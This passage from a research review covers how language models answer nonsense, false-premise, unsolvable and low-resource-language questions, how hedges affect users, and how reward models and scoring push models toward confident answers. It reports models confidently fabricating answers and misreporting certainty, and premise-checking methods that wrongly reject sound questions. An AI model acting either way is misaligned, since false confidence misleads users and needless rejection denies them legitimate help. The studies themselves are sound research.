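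The study attributes mirages to a gap in training. Training adjusts p(answer | question, image), the probability of each answer given a question and an image. Every training example includes a matching image, so the training objective does not constrain p(answer | question, no image). When the image is missing, the model in effect fills in the one most likely to accompany the question and answers about that. A question about a rash would then get an answer suited to a typical photograph of a rash.

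Failures involving a missing attachment are easier to prevent than the others, because ordinary software can check whether a message has an attachment before the model replies. That kind of check can't detect a premise missing from a word problem or a legal term that doesn't exist.

### Unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek

Most of these tests are in English. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants into French and Greek. The unsolvable variants lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. Under the standard prompt, models had to solve each problem step by step. A second prompt also allowed them to declare a problem unsolvable.

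The researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. It worked best in English for all six models, but a single probe trained on all the languages together did at least as well as separate ones, so the signal is largely shared between languages. They then checked how often the probe's prediction matched the verdict in the model's text. These are the rates of agreement on the unsolvable problems for the four models tested in all three languages:

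| Model | English, standard prompt | English, may declare unsolvable | Greek, standard prompt | Greek, may declare unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.1% | 76.2% | 28.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% | 79.6% | 50.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 77.3% | 53.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 51.0% | 30.5% | 52.3% |

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that multilingual models report their internal assessment of whether a problem is solvable more faithfully in languages other than English. But the differences are small, and the cases counted as agreement include some where the probe and the model's text both wrongly treat a problem as solvable. The prompt had a far larger effect than the language. All six models declared many more problems unsolvable when the instructions mentioned that a problem might be.

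That prompt also led Gemma and the two Qwen models to reject more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English, though they flagged unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages. Misreading could explain these false alarms. If a model misses a condition in a Greek problem, the problem will seem to lack a necessary fact, and the model will reject it. Supplying the English version, as Kang and colleagues did, would show how many of the false alarms come from misreading. They are probably more common in Yoruba and Dinka, which have far less training text than Greek.

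### Rejecting sound questions

BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so it can't measure how often a model rejects questions that make sense. A model that rejected everything would score 100%, even though it would also reject "Which flavours of quark are in a proton?" That question sounds as odd as the torque question, but it has an answer, because physicists call the types of quark flavours.

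Tests that include sound questions suggest that models seldom reject them by default. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The requests in each pair were identical except that one had a flawed premise. The models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the sound ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of questions with false premises but refused only 0.7% of answerable questions. The sound questions in these tests are mostly ordinary, though, so the results don't show how models treat sound questions that look strange.

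False alarms become a serious problem when developers add methods for catching false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared such methods with simply asking the model to answer. The methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. Many of them have the model list a question's assumptions and check each one. When Gemini 3 Flash did this for questions about cancer without consulting any documents, it correctly rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones.

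How much this matters depends on how often people ask defective questions. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real user questions and judged that about 13% had a false premise. They used this share to weight the scores for each kind of question, which run from 1 to 5:

Expected score = 0.13 × (score with false premises) + 0.87 × (score with true premises)

Suppose plain answering scores 2 on questions with false premises and 4.9 on the rest, while a suspicious method scores 4.5 and 3.5. Weighted by how common each kind of question is, their expected scores are about 4.5 and 3.6, so plain answering scores higher even though it accepts most false premises. It also came first in the researchers' results. But the formula gives equal weight to accepting a false premise and making an unnecessary correction, and advice based on a false belief may harm a cancer patient more than an unnecessary correction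 would. False premises could also be more common in medicine or law, where users know less about the subject.

### From English nonsense to unfamiliar languages

The gains on BullshitBench are evidence that developers can train models to object to nonsense. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 pushed back clearly on 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91%. Arena infers that the ability comes from particular training choices rather than from size or reasoning. The scores don't show what Anthropic changed, but Gu and colleagues tripled one model's rate of abstention in an experiment, which directly supports Arena's inference.

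Even in English, models don't easily pick up the habit from one another. Anthropic says that the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained models on large numbers of exchanges with Claude. Ashita Orbis calculated that those models averaged 0.65 out of 2 on BullshitBench, about the same as models with no known link to Claude (0.66) and less than half of Claude's own average (1.35).

Two findings give some reason to hope that the habit will carry over to other languages. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found a signal of solvability that was largely shared between English, French and Greek. In Bansal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, was the one that declined to translate most of the Dinka sentences, even though the prompt named the language.

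But spotting English nonsense depends on extensive training in English. A model can object to "Fiduciary Intensity" because its training data includes a great deal of legal writing in which the term never appears. It has no comparable basis for distinguishing a made-up Dinka word from a real one it never learned. A model trained to challenge unfamiliar terms might therefore wrongly tell speakers of small languages that their words don't exist, as GPT-3 did.

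## How people judge hedged and confident answers

A warning helps users only if they heed it. Researchers measure how people respond to an answer in at least four ways: which of two answers a rater prefers, how likely the answer seems to be correct, how much the reader trusts the system, and whether the reader acts on the answer. A hedged answer can score poorly on the first three measures and still leave the reader better off.

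The question in Zulu asks how long to boil soaked beans, but the model misreads it as being about soaking. The model could reply just "Twelve hours", or it could add that it read the question as being about soaking and ask the user to correct it if that is wrong. A rater may prefer the first reply because it is short and direct. The second makes twelve hours seem less likely to be right, and it may discourage the user from asking in Zulu again. But it also lets the user spot and correct the mistake at once, when they might otherwise boil the beans for twelve hours.

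### Medical questions with and without hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and picked the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

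One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges were placed at random on right and wrong answers, so they gave no clue about which answers to believe.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
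| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer agreed with the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

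First-person hedges made people less confident in the system's answers and less keen to use it, yet the share of questions they got right rose by about nine percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from questions the system got wrong. On those questions, 34% of people's final answers drew on their own web search after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after an unhedged one. The group without the system did best, because half of the system's answers were wrong and the other groups accepted them too readily.

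Kim and colleagues did not ask which answers people preferred. They had not planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so that part of the result is less certain. The first-person hedges lowered one part of trust, people's wish to use the system, but hardly changed the other, their belief that it was competent and honest.

Impersonal hedges had weaker effects than first-person ones, and chance could explain every difference between the group that saw them and the group that saw no hedges. Within each group, though, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an impersonal hedge introduced the answer, and from 79.5% to 73.4% when a first-person hedge did, a drop that could be chance. Perhaps "It's not clear" casts doubt on one answer, while "I'm not sure" makes people wary of the whole system. The participants' explanations fit this, since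 about 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The evidence is weak, because a direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge found a clear difference only in how much people wanted to use the system.

The first person is also better when a model has misread a message, because telling a Swahili speaker "Your question is unclear" would blame them for the model's poor Swahili.

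### Answers with no hedge at all

Most answers don't indicate how confident the model is. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a game about the capitals of little-known countries to test how people treat such answers. Players saw only the opening words of an answer from a fictional AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on the answer or to look up the capital later. The 25 players, all in the United States, each judged 106 openings.

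People relied on an answer 89% of the time when its opening was emphatic ("I'm certain it's"), 86% when it was plain ("The answer is"), and 10% when it was hedged. People therefore treat a plain answer almost as if the model had said it was certain. The answer of 55 kittens from gpt-oss-20b did not need the word "definitely" to look reliable.

The researchers then recruited 25 new players for each of three longer versions of the game. In each of 50 rounds, players saw Marvin's full answer, made their choice, and then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

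In the first version, Marvin hedged only when it was wrong. Players learned to use the hedges, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and about 1% of hedged ones. In the second version, five of the first 20 answers were emphatic but wrong, and players relied on these 73% of the time. In the third, five of the first 20 answers were right but hedged.

The confident errors did more lasting harm. Players who first saw needless hedges scored 66% in the early rounds but 98% once Marvin's wording matched its accuracy. Those who first saw confident errors scored 76% and then only 86%, and they also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more often. So a few needless hedges don't necessarily teach people to ignore hedges for good. But the groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who were not trying. The players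 also learned the right answer every time, which seldom happens when someone asks a chat model a question in Yoruba.

### The same hedge in French, German and Japanese

Rathi and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-4o words its answers in five languages and also tested how people read those words. They gave a similar game to people fluent in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language. Each person judged 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions in both. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak hedges in it.

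French and German speakers treated weak and moderate hedges about the same in their own language as in English. German speakers relied on strongly worded answers somewhat less in German than in English. In Japanese, people relied on answers more than in English whatever the phrasing, even with weak hedges, so the extra hedges in GPT-4o's Japanese answers may not make readers more careful.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer that a model had worded strongly. They multiplied the share of strong openings that people relied on by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong:

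| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on wrong answers, GPT-4o | Estimated reliance on wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 55% |

The participants saw only openings, so nobody in the experiment relied on a wrong answer. The estimate assumes that people accept a strongly worded wrong answer as readily as a right one. That is plausible for the capital of a country they know little about, but less so for a subject they know well enough to spot mistakes.

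The estimate also counts only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. In English, people would then rely on about three strongly worded wrong answers out of every 100 answers of any kind, compared with five in German and at most five in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues rank Japanese as the riskiest language, but by this measure German is at least as risky. A full count would add wrong answers with weaker wording, which Japanese readers are also more likely to accept.

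The English figure of 66% is well below the 89% in the Marvin game, although the two tasks were similar. The people and the phrases differed, so a reliance rate from one experiment poorly predicts the rate for another group of readers, and would be an even worse predictor for readers of Zulu or Yoruba. A developer who translates "I'm not sure" into Yoruba cannot assume that readers will take it as seriously as English speakers do.

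### What "I think" means to different readers

Readers of one language also disagree with each other. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked online workers to score 10,000 model-written sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, regardless of whether they were true. Five workers scored each sentence. Scores ranged from 45 to 65 for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" and from 55 to 70 for "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height". A sentence that began "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year" got scores from 25 to 45, although workers were supposed to give refusals a 0.

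These ranges understate the disagreement because Tao and colleagues kept only scores within one standard deviation of the average that a group of reliable workers gave to sentences of the same strength. If all the workers had resembled that group and their scores had followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the scores would have remained, but only about a quarter did (12,762 of 50,000). Carelessness explains some of this, since some workers gave 100 to outright refusals. But Tao and colleagues accept that people also interpret the same words differently, and they consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

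Disagreement about tone matters most when it leads people to act differently. The Marvin game shows how many of the 25 players would have relied on particular openings:

| Opening | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm confused, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

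Almost all players agreed about the phrases at either end, but "I think it's" divided them, with 11 relying on the answer and 14 choosing to look it up. A model that uses this phrase when it has doubts will warn some readers and reassure others. The figures are rough. "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20%, while "I am not confident, maybe it's" scored no more than 8%, and the contraction can hardly explain the gap. A developer who wants a warning to work for most readers should still choose a phrase near the top of the table.

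### What raters reward

Raters who compare answers for preference training do not bear the consequences of a wrong answer, as readers who rely on it do, and they may know little about the subject. Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges in four public collections of preference data, which record the chosen and rejected texts in each comparison. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

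Raters also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The bias is therefore against hedging rather than for emphasis, and it is small. About 50 out of 1,000 rejected texts contained a hedge, compared with about 45 out of 1,000 chosen ones. The bias can still affect a chat model, because training repeats such choices many times.

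Counts like these cannot show why raters chose as they did, since the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone by giving five models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively or in a cautious and uncertain way. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. One group of raters scored the answers' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

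Assertiveness correlated with higher quality scores (0.68). Raters missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They counted more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' normal tone, while the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' count isn't neutral, since they knew what they were looking for, but it is probably more accurate than that of raters working quickly.

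Raters also missed more errors of inconsistency when the answer was assertive. Hosking and colleagues use this term for answers that misstate or change information from the request, which is the type of error closest to a misreading. Raters needed no outside knowledge to find these errors because they could see the request. In a related experiment, such errors had little effect on overall scores, while refusing to answer lowered scores more than anything else.

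Raters noticed when an answer had nothing to do with the request. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes paired a real answer with one the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the unrelated answer lower more than 97% of the time. They would probably notice if a model translated a Dinka health notice as a football report, but they could easily miss a wrong dose in an otherwise faithful translation.

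### When marking down a hedge is reasonable

Raters have good reason to dislike many hedges. Under the cautious instruction, one of Hosking and colleagues' models responded to a request for a sloe gin recipe by saying it knew little about sloe gin and explaining how to make ordinary gin instead. Another model declined to help in case the drink was dangerous or illegal. A rater who wanted sloe gin would be right to prefer a confident recipe.

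Many models also hedge in the wrong places. Tao and colleagues tested whether models worded their right answers more confidently than their wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without instructions to hedge, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62 and GPT-5 scored 0.50, the same as guessing, so readers could not use GPT-5's hedges to judge whether an answer was right. When the prompt asked for precise hedges, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to 0.82, but GPT-5's rose only to 0.53.

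Even a hedge placed at random can be worth having if the model is wrong often enough. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are right, *L* the accuracy that readers lose when a right answer carries a hedge, and *G* the accuracy that they gain when a wrong answer carries one:

Average gain from a hedge = (1 − a) × G − a × L

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges had a *G* of 8.4 points and an *L* of 3 to 4 points, so random hedges help readers only if the system gets fewer than about 70% of its answers right. For impersonal hedges, with a *G* of 15.2 and an *L* of 11.7, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough, and the formula leaves out one benefit, since people who had seen first-person hedges were also more careful with the unhedged answers. But the reasoning suggests that the same hedging habit can help readers in one language and not in another. If Qwen3-4B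 hedged every answer to a school maths problem, the hedges would be a nuisance in English but justified nine times out of ten in Zulu.

Raters who give hedged answers lower ratings may also be responding to real differences in quality. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore do better by picking the emphatic answer than by choosing at random.

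Such a rater is judging tone, which a model can change without becoming more accurate. Almost half of those emphatic answers were wrong. If two models give the same wrong answer and only one hedges, the hedged answer is better for the user, but a rater who cannot tell that it is wrong has no reason to prefer it. The problem is likely to be worse for answers in Swahili or Dinka, because fewer raters can check what the message meant. Da Silva and Eicher's raters may have missed errors for the same reason.

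Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to find mistakes. Their results also show that raters don't always demand an assertive tone. Answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B when the two had the same quality scores.

### Clarifying questions and the feeling of being understood

A model that is unsure what a user wants can also ask before it answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect what people do next. In the study, 180 people used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one reply per decision. One of the three replies was sound, and the other two each broke a requirement the user had stated.

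In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that was suitable for self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
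| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted sound replies 15 points more often and faulty ones 13 points more often, so the questions made them more willing to accept a reply but not much better at telling a good one from a bad one. They accepted a fault 60% of the time when it was in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was elsewhere.

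Some of this effect may come from the replies rather than the questions. The assistant followed the user's preferences after asking about them but otherwise picked between the options at random, so its replies without questions would have suited people less well. It is harder to explain this way why people were more accepting of faults in the parts that the assistant had asked about. In those parts, a choice that matched what the user had just said seems to have distracted people from the broken requirement.

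The questions also concerned preferences, and the assistant never suggested that it had trouble understanding. The result is still a reason for caution, because a user who answers "Do you mean boiling or soaking?" may conclude that the model has now understood the whole message and read the rest of the reply less carefully.

### Warnings about a misread message

None of these experiments had raters compare a confident misreading with the same answer prefaced by "I may have misread your message". Most of the hedges expressed doubt about a fact, so the results apply only partly to misreadings.

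Hedging probably has a similar effect on reliance when a model says it does not understand the input. Two of Marvin's openings, "I'm confused" and "I have uncertainties about the question", came close to admitting this, and each was followed by a guess. None of the players relied on either. They had seen a clear question in English, so the result shows only that people take this kind of doubt at least as seriously as doubt about a fact.

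The effect on trust is harder to predict. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use a system that said "I'm not sure". But Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversational agents explained that they had failed to understand and offered users ways to continue. This reduced the effort users felt they had to make and strengthened their trust that the agent was attending to what they said. The results may differ because users can rephrase a question that the model misunderstood, but can't help a model that is unsure of a fact they don't know themselves, such as the capital of Palau.

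*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against its source, but this offers less protection when the model has misread the question. If a model wrongly takes a question to be about how long to soak beans and answers twelve hours, a page about soaking beans will confirm that this is a sensible time. The user can instead check how the model interpreted the question.

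Preferences would then depend on who compares the answers. Suppose gpt-oss-20b had added to its answer of 55, "I took Patchy's kittens to be three times Trixie's 12, but I am not sure of the Swahili." The person who wrote the problem would see the mistake immediately and probably prefer this reply to the number alone. A rater who doesn't read Swahili would see two replies with the same total, one of which is longer and hedged.

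## Why training favours confident answers, and what changes it

A developer who uses that rater's choice in preference training rewards the model for leaving out the hedge. Recent models still mostly leave it out. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Some questions lacked a detail needed to tell what they referred to, so a model had to guess it to answer. These answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, but only 27 of 471 mentioned the guess or the missing detail.

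Researchers have looked for the cause of confident answers in reward models, test scoring and fine-tuning. Some remedies teach a model to decline, while others give it a translation so that it can answer.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Raters choose hedged answers slightly less often than plain ones, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to give hedged answers lower rewards. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated this effect by adding random confidence scores to existing answers. One copy of an answer ended with a score of 7 to 10, and an otherwise identical copy with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was bad.

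Preference training seems to pass this bias on to chat models. On common-sense questions, two models stated a wide range of confidence before preference training and mostly high confidence after it. To test the cause, Leng and colleagues further trained a reward model to score good answers higher when they stated high confidence and bad answers higher when they stated low confidence, then repeated the preference training. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.44 points lower than after standard preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Training that asked for confidence scores but kept the original reward model worked less well, so the reward model was at least part of the cause.

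The researchers also tried keeping the reward model and correcting its scores:

Corrected score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here "score" means the points an answer gets with its confidence statement removed. If an answer states 90% confidence and scores 1 point above the recent average, it gains 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. If it scores 1 point below, it loses 0.8 points.

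Neither correction needs anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, which makes them easier to apply, but both depend on the reward model's scores. A reward model that can't interpret Swahili may give an above-average score to a fluent answer based on a misreading of the question, and the formula will then reward the chat model for expressing confidence in that answer.

Verbal hedges trigger the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The models also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. After a correction, they favoured unhedged answers on questions where they could already rank the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers where they could not. This would be useful for languages the reward model handles poorly, but the result doesn't show whether it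 holds for them.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also want their models to do well on public tests, most of which mark each answer as right or wrong. OpenAI examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, which scores zero. Qwen3-4B solves 8% of a set of school maths problems in Zulu, so it scores 8 points per 100 problems by answering them all and none by declining.

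OpenAI proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

Expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering all 100 Zulu problems would score 8 − 92 = −84. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

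OpenAI argues from incentives, not from an experiment, but other researchers have varied the reward during training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small models. Qwen 2.5 3B became overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. It became well calibrated when the reward used the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for one given with 10% confidence. Two other small models showed a similar pattern, apart from one case that the paper attributes to badly formatted answers. Similarly, the model that Kirichenko and colleagues followed through training abstained less after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

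### Fine-tuning and the languages it leaves out

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples. In instruction-tuning, an early step in making a chat model, the examples are requests paired with good replies. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three base models before and after this step. These are the averages on multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, where guessing would score 25%:

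| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1 points | 31.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1 points | 18.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1 points | 5.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1 points | 6.6 points | 4.6 points |
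| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3 points | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3 points | 7.3 points | 3.8 points |

Calibration got worse in every row, even though the tuning data came mainly from high-resource languages. The data included no Yoruba, yet tuning raised the models' confidence in Yoruba without changing their accuracy, so they became overconfident. On a second test in 29 languages, however, Mistral 7B's average calibration error fell slightly after tuning, from 15.0 points to about 13.

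Label smoothing, the remedy in the last column, changes the target that the model learns to predict. Ordinary training gives the correct token a target probability of 1. Smoothing at rate β spreads a little of that over all K possibilities:

Target for the correct token = 1 − β + β/K

Target for every other token = β/K

With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the training targets would be 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. Huang and colleagues applied smoothing only to the existing tuning data, adding no low-resource languages, and accuracy hardly changed. But smoothing discourages high confidence on every input, so a model could stop overstating its average accuracy in Yoruba without getting better at identifying which Yoruba questions it has misread.

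### The default response to an unfamiliar input

Fine-tuning also affects how a model answers unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that these answers drift towards the responses given to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they had the pre-trained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers.

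When the fine-tuning data gave the correct answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", it said "I don't know" more often instead. They then trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random. That model said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so it had not learned when to use the phrase.

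The researchers argue that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers usually look like. A multiple-choice experiment shows this. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split.

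Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a right answer scored 2 points and either a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when abstaining scored 0 instead. With that change, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, since 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.

If the same thing happens with languages, a developer whose Yoruba training examples all have fluent, complete answers is teaching the model to answer fluently even when it can't understand a Yoruba message. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did not test this, because their unfamiliar questions asked for facts the model didn't know, in the same style as the training questions. A model can also misread a question whose words all look familiar, so it may have to recognise a misreading in some other way.

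### Translating only the questions a model misreads

A model that answers a Swahili speaker with "I don't know" avoids giving a wrong answer but leaves the question unanswered. Often the model needs only a translation, so Kang and colleagues tried supplying one when a probe indicated that the model had misread the problem. In their method, selective translation, Qwen3-4B first attempts the problem. If the probe flags the attempt, GPT-4.1 translates the problem into English, and Qwen3-4B starts again with the translation in its reasoning trace.

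| Test | Unaided | Selective translation | Share translated | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath-Low, all ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 19.3% | 89.4% |
| PolyMath-Low, Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 86.4% | 85.3% |
| PolyMath-Low, Telugu | 69.9% | 77.1% | 37.9% | 80.5% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, all ten languages | 72.7% | 74.3% | 20.8% | 76.5% |

On the school maths problems of PolyMath-Low, translating about a fifth of the inputs gave 83% of the gain from translating everything. On the multiple-choice science questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite, translating a similar share gave only 42%, probably because the probe was less accurate there. The translations also have to be in a language that the model reads well. Translating into English worked better overall than translating into Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu, and results worsened as the target language became lower-resource.

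In Kang and Kim's measurements, selective translation raised the average time per question from 11.8 to 14.1 seconds because some problems are solved twice. Kang and colleagues found that the detector does almost as well with only the first 4,096 tokens of the trace, so a developer could stop a long attempt early.

### Teaching the model when to ask for a translation

Kang and Kim's training method, Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning (LUAR), teaches a model to call a translator partway through its reasoning when it is unlikely to succeed without one.

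The training needs to know which questions a translation would help with. For each question, the original model makes four attempts without a translation and four with a correct English version. Let *d* be the share of right answers without the translation and *t* the share with it. The question gets the label "useful" if:

t ≥ d + δ, with δ = 0.5

Suppose the model solves a problem in one of four direct attempts and three of four attempts with the translation. Then *d* is 0.25 and *t* is 0.75, which just meets the threshold. If it had solved only two of the four with the translation, the problem would not get the label. With so few attempts, some labels will be wrong. A problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving, with or without the translation, would get the label by luck about one time in seven.

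In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate one of its own correct solutions to each of about 10,000 maths problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The solution includes a translator call if the model got even one more attempt right with translation than without it. This looser rule gives the model many examples of calling the translator before it has to learn when to do so.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 10,000 or so problems. The model writes eight responses to each problem, choosing for itself whether to call the translator, and each response earns a reward:

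| Final answer | Translator called | Translation labelled useful | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |
| Right | No | Yes or no | 1 |
| Right | Yes | No | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Yes or no | Yes or no | 0 |

Kang and Kim call the 0.1 bonus or penalty γ. It applies only if some of the eight responses call the translator and others don't. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

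In the worked case, the average reward is 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825 for calling the translator and 0.25 for answering directly. For a problem that the model solves three times in four with or without the translator, the average reward is 0.675 for calling and 0.75 for answering directly. Most of the incentive to call therefore comes from the extra correct answers, while the penalty discourages needless calls. When Kang and Kim rewarded only correctness, the model called the translator increasingly often during training, and average accuracy was 53.14%. When they penalised every successful call, the model called too rarely, and accuracy was 50.33%. LUAR averaged 54.39%.

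### How LUAR compares with prompting

Kang and Kim also tried two methods that need no training. In self-assessment, the model gets a translation only if it reports that it did not understand the question. In the other method, the model can call a translation tool, with instructions to use it for languages it isn't confident of interpreting. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Average over four tests | Share translated | Yoruba, PolyMath-Low | Zulu, PolyMath-Low |
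|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 44.93% | 0% | 8.53% | 8.00% |
| Self-assessment | 46.96% | 15.0% | 5.07% | 4.53% |
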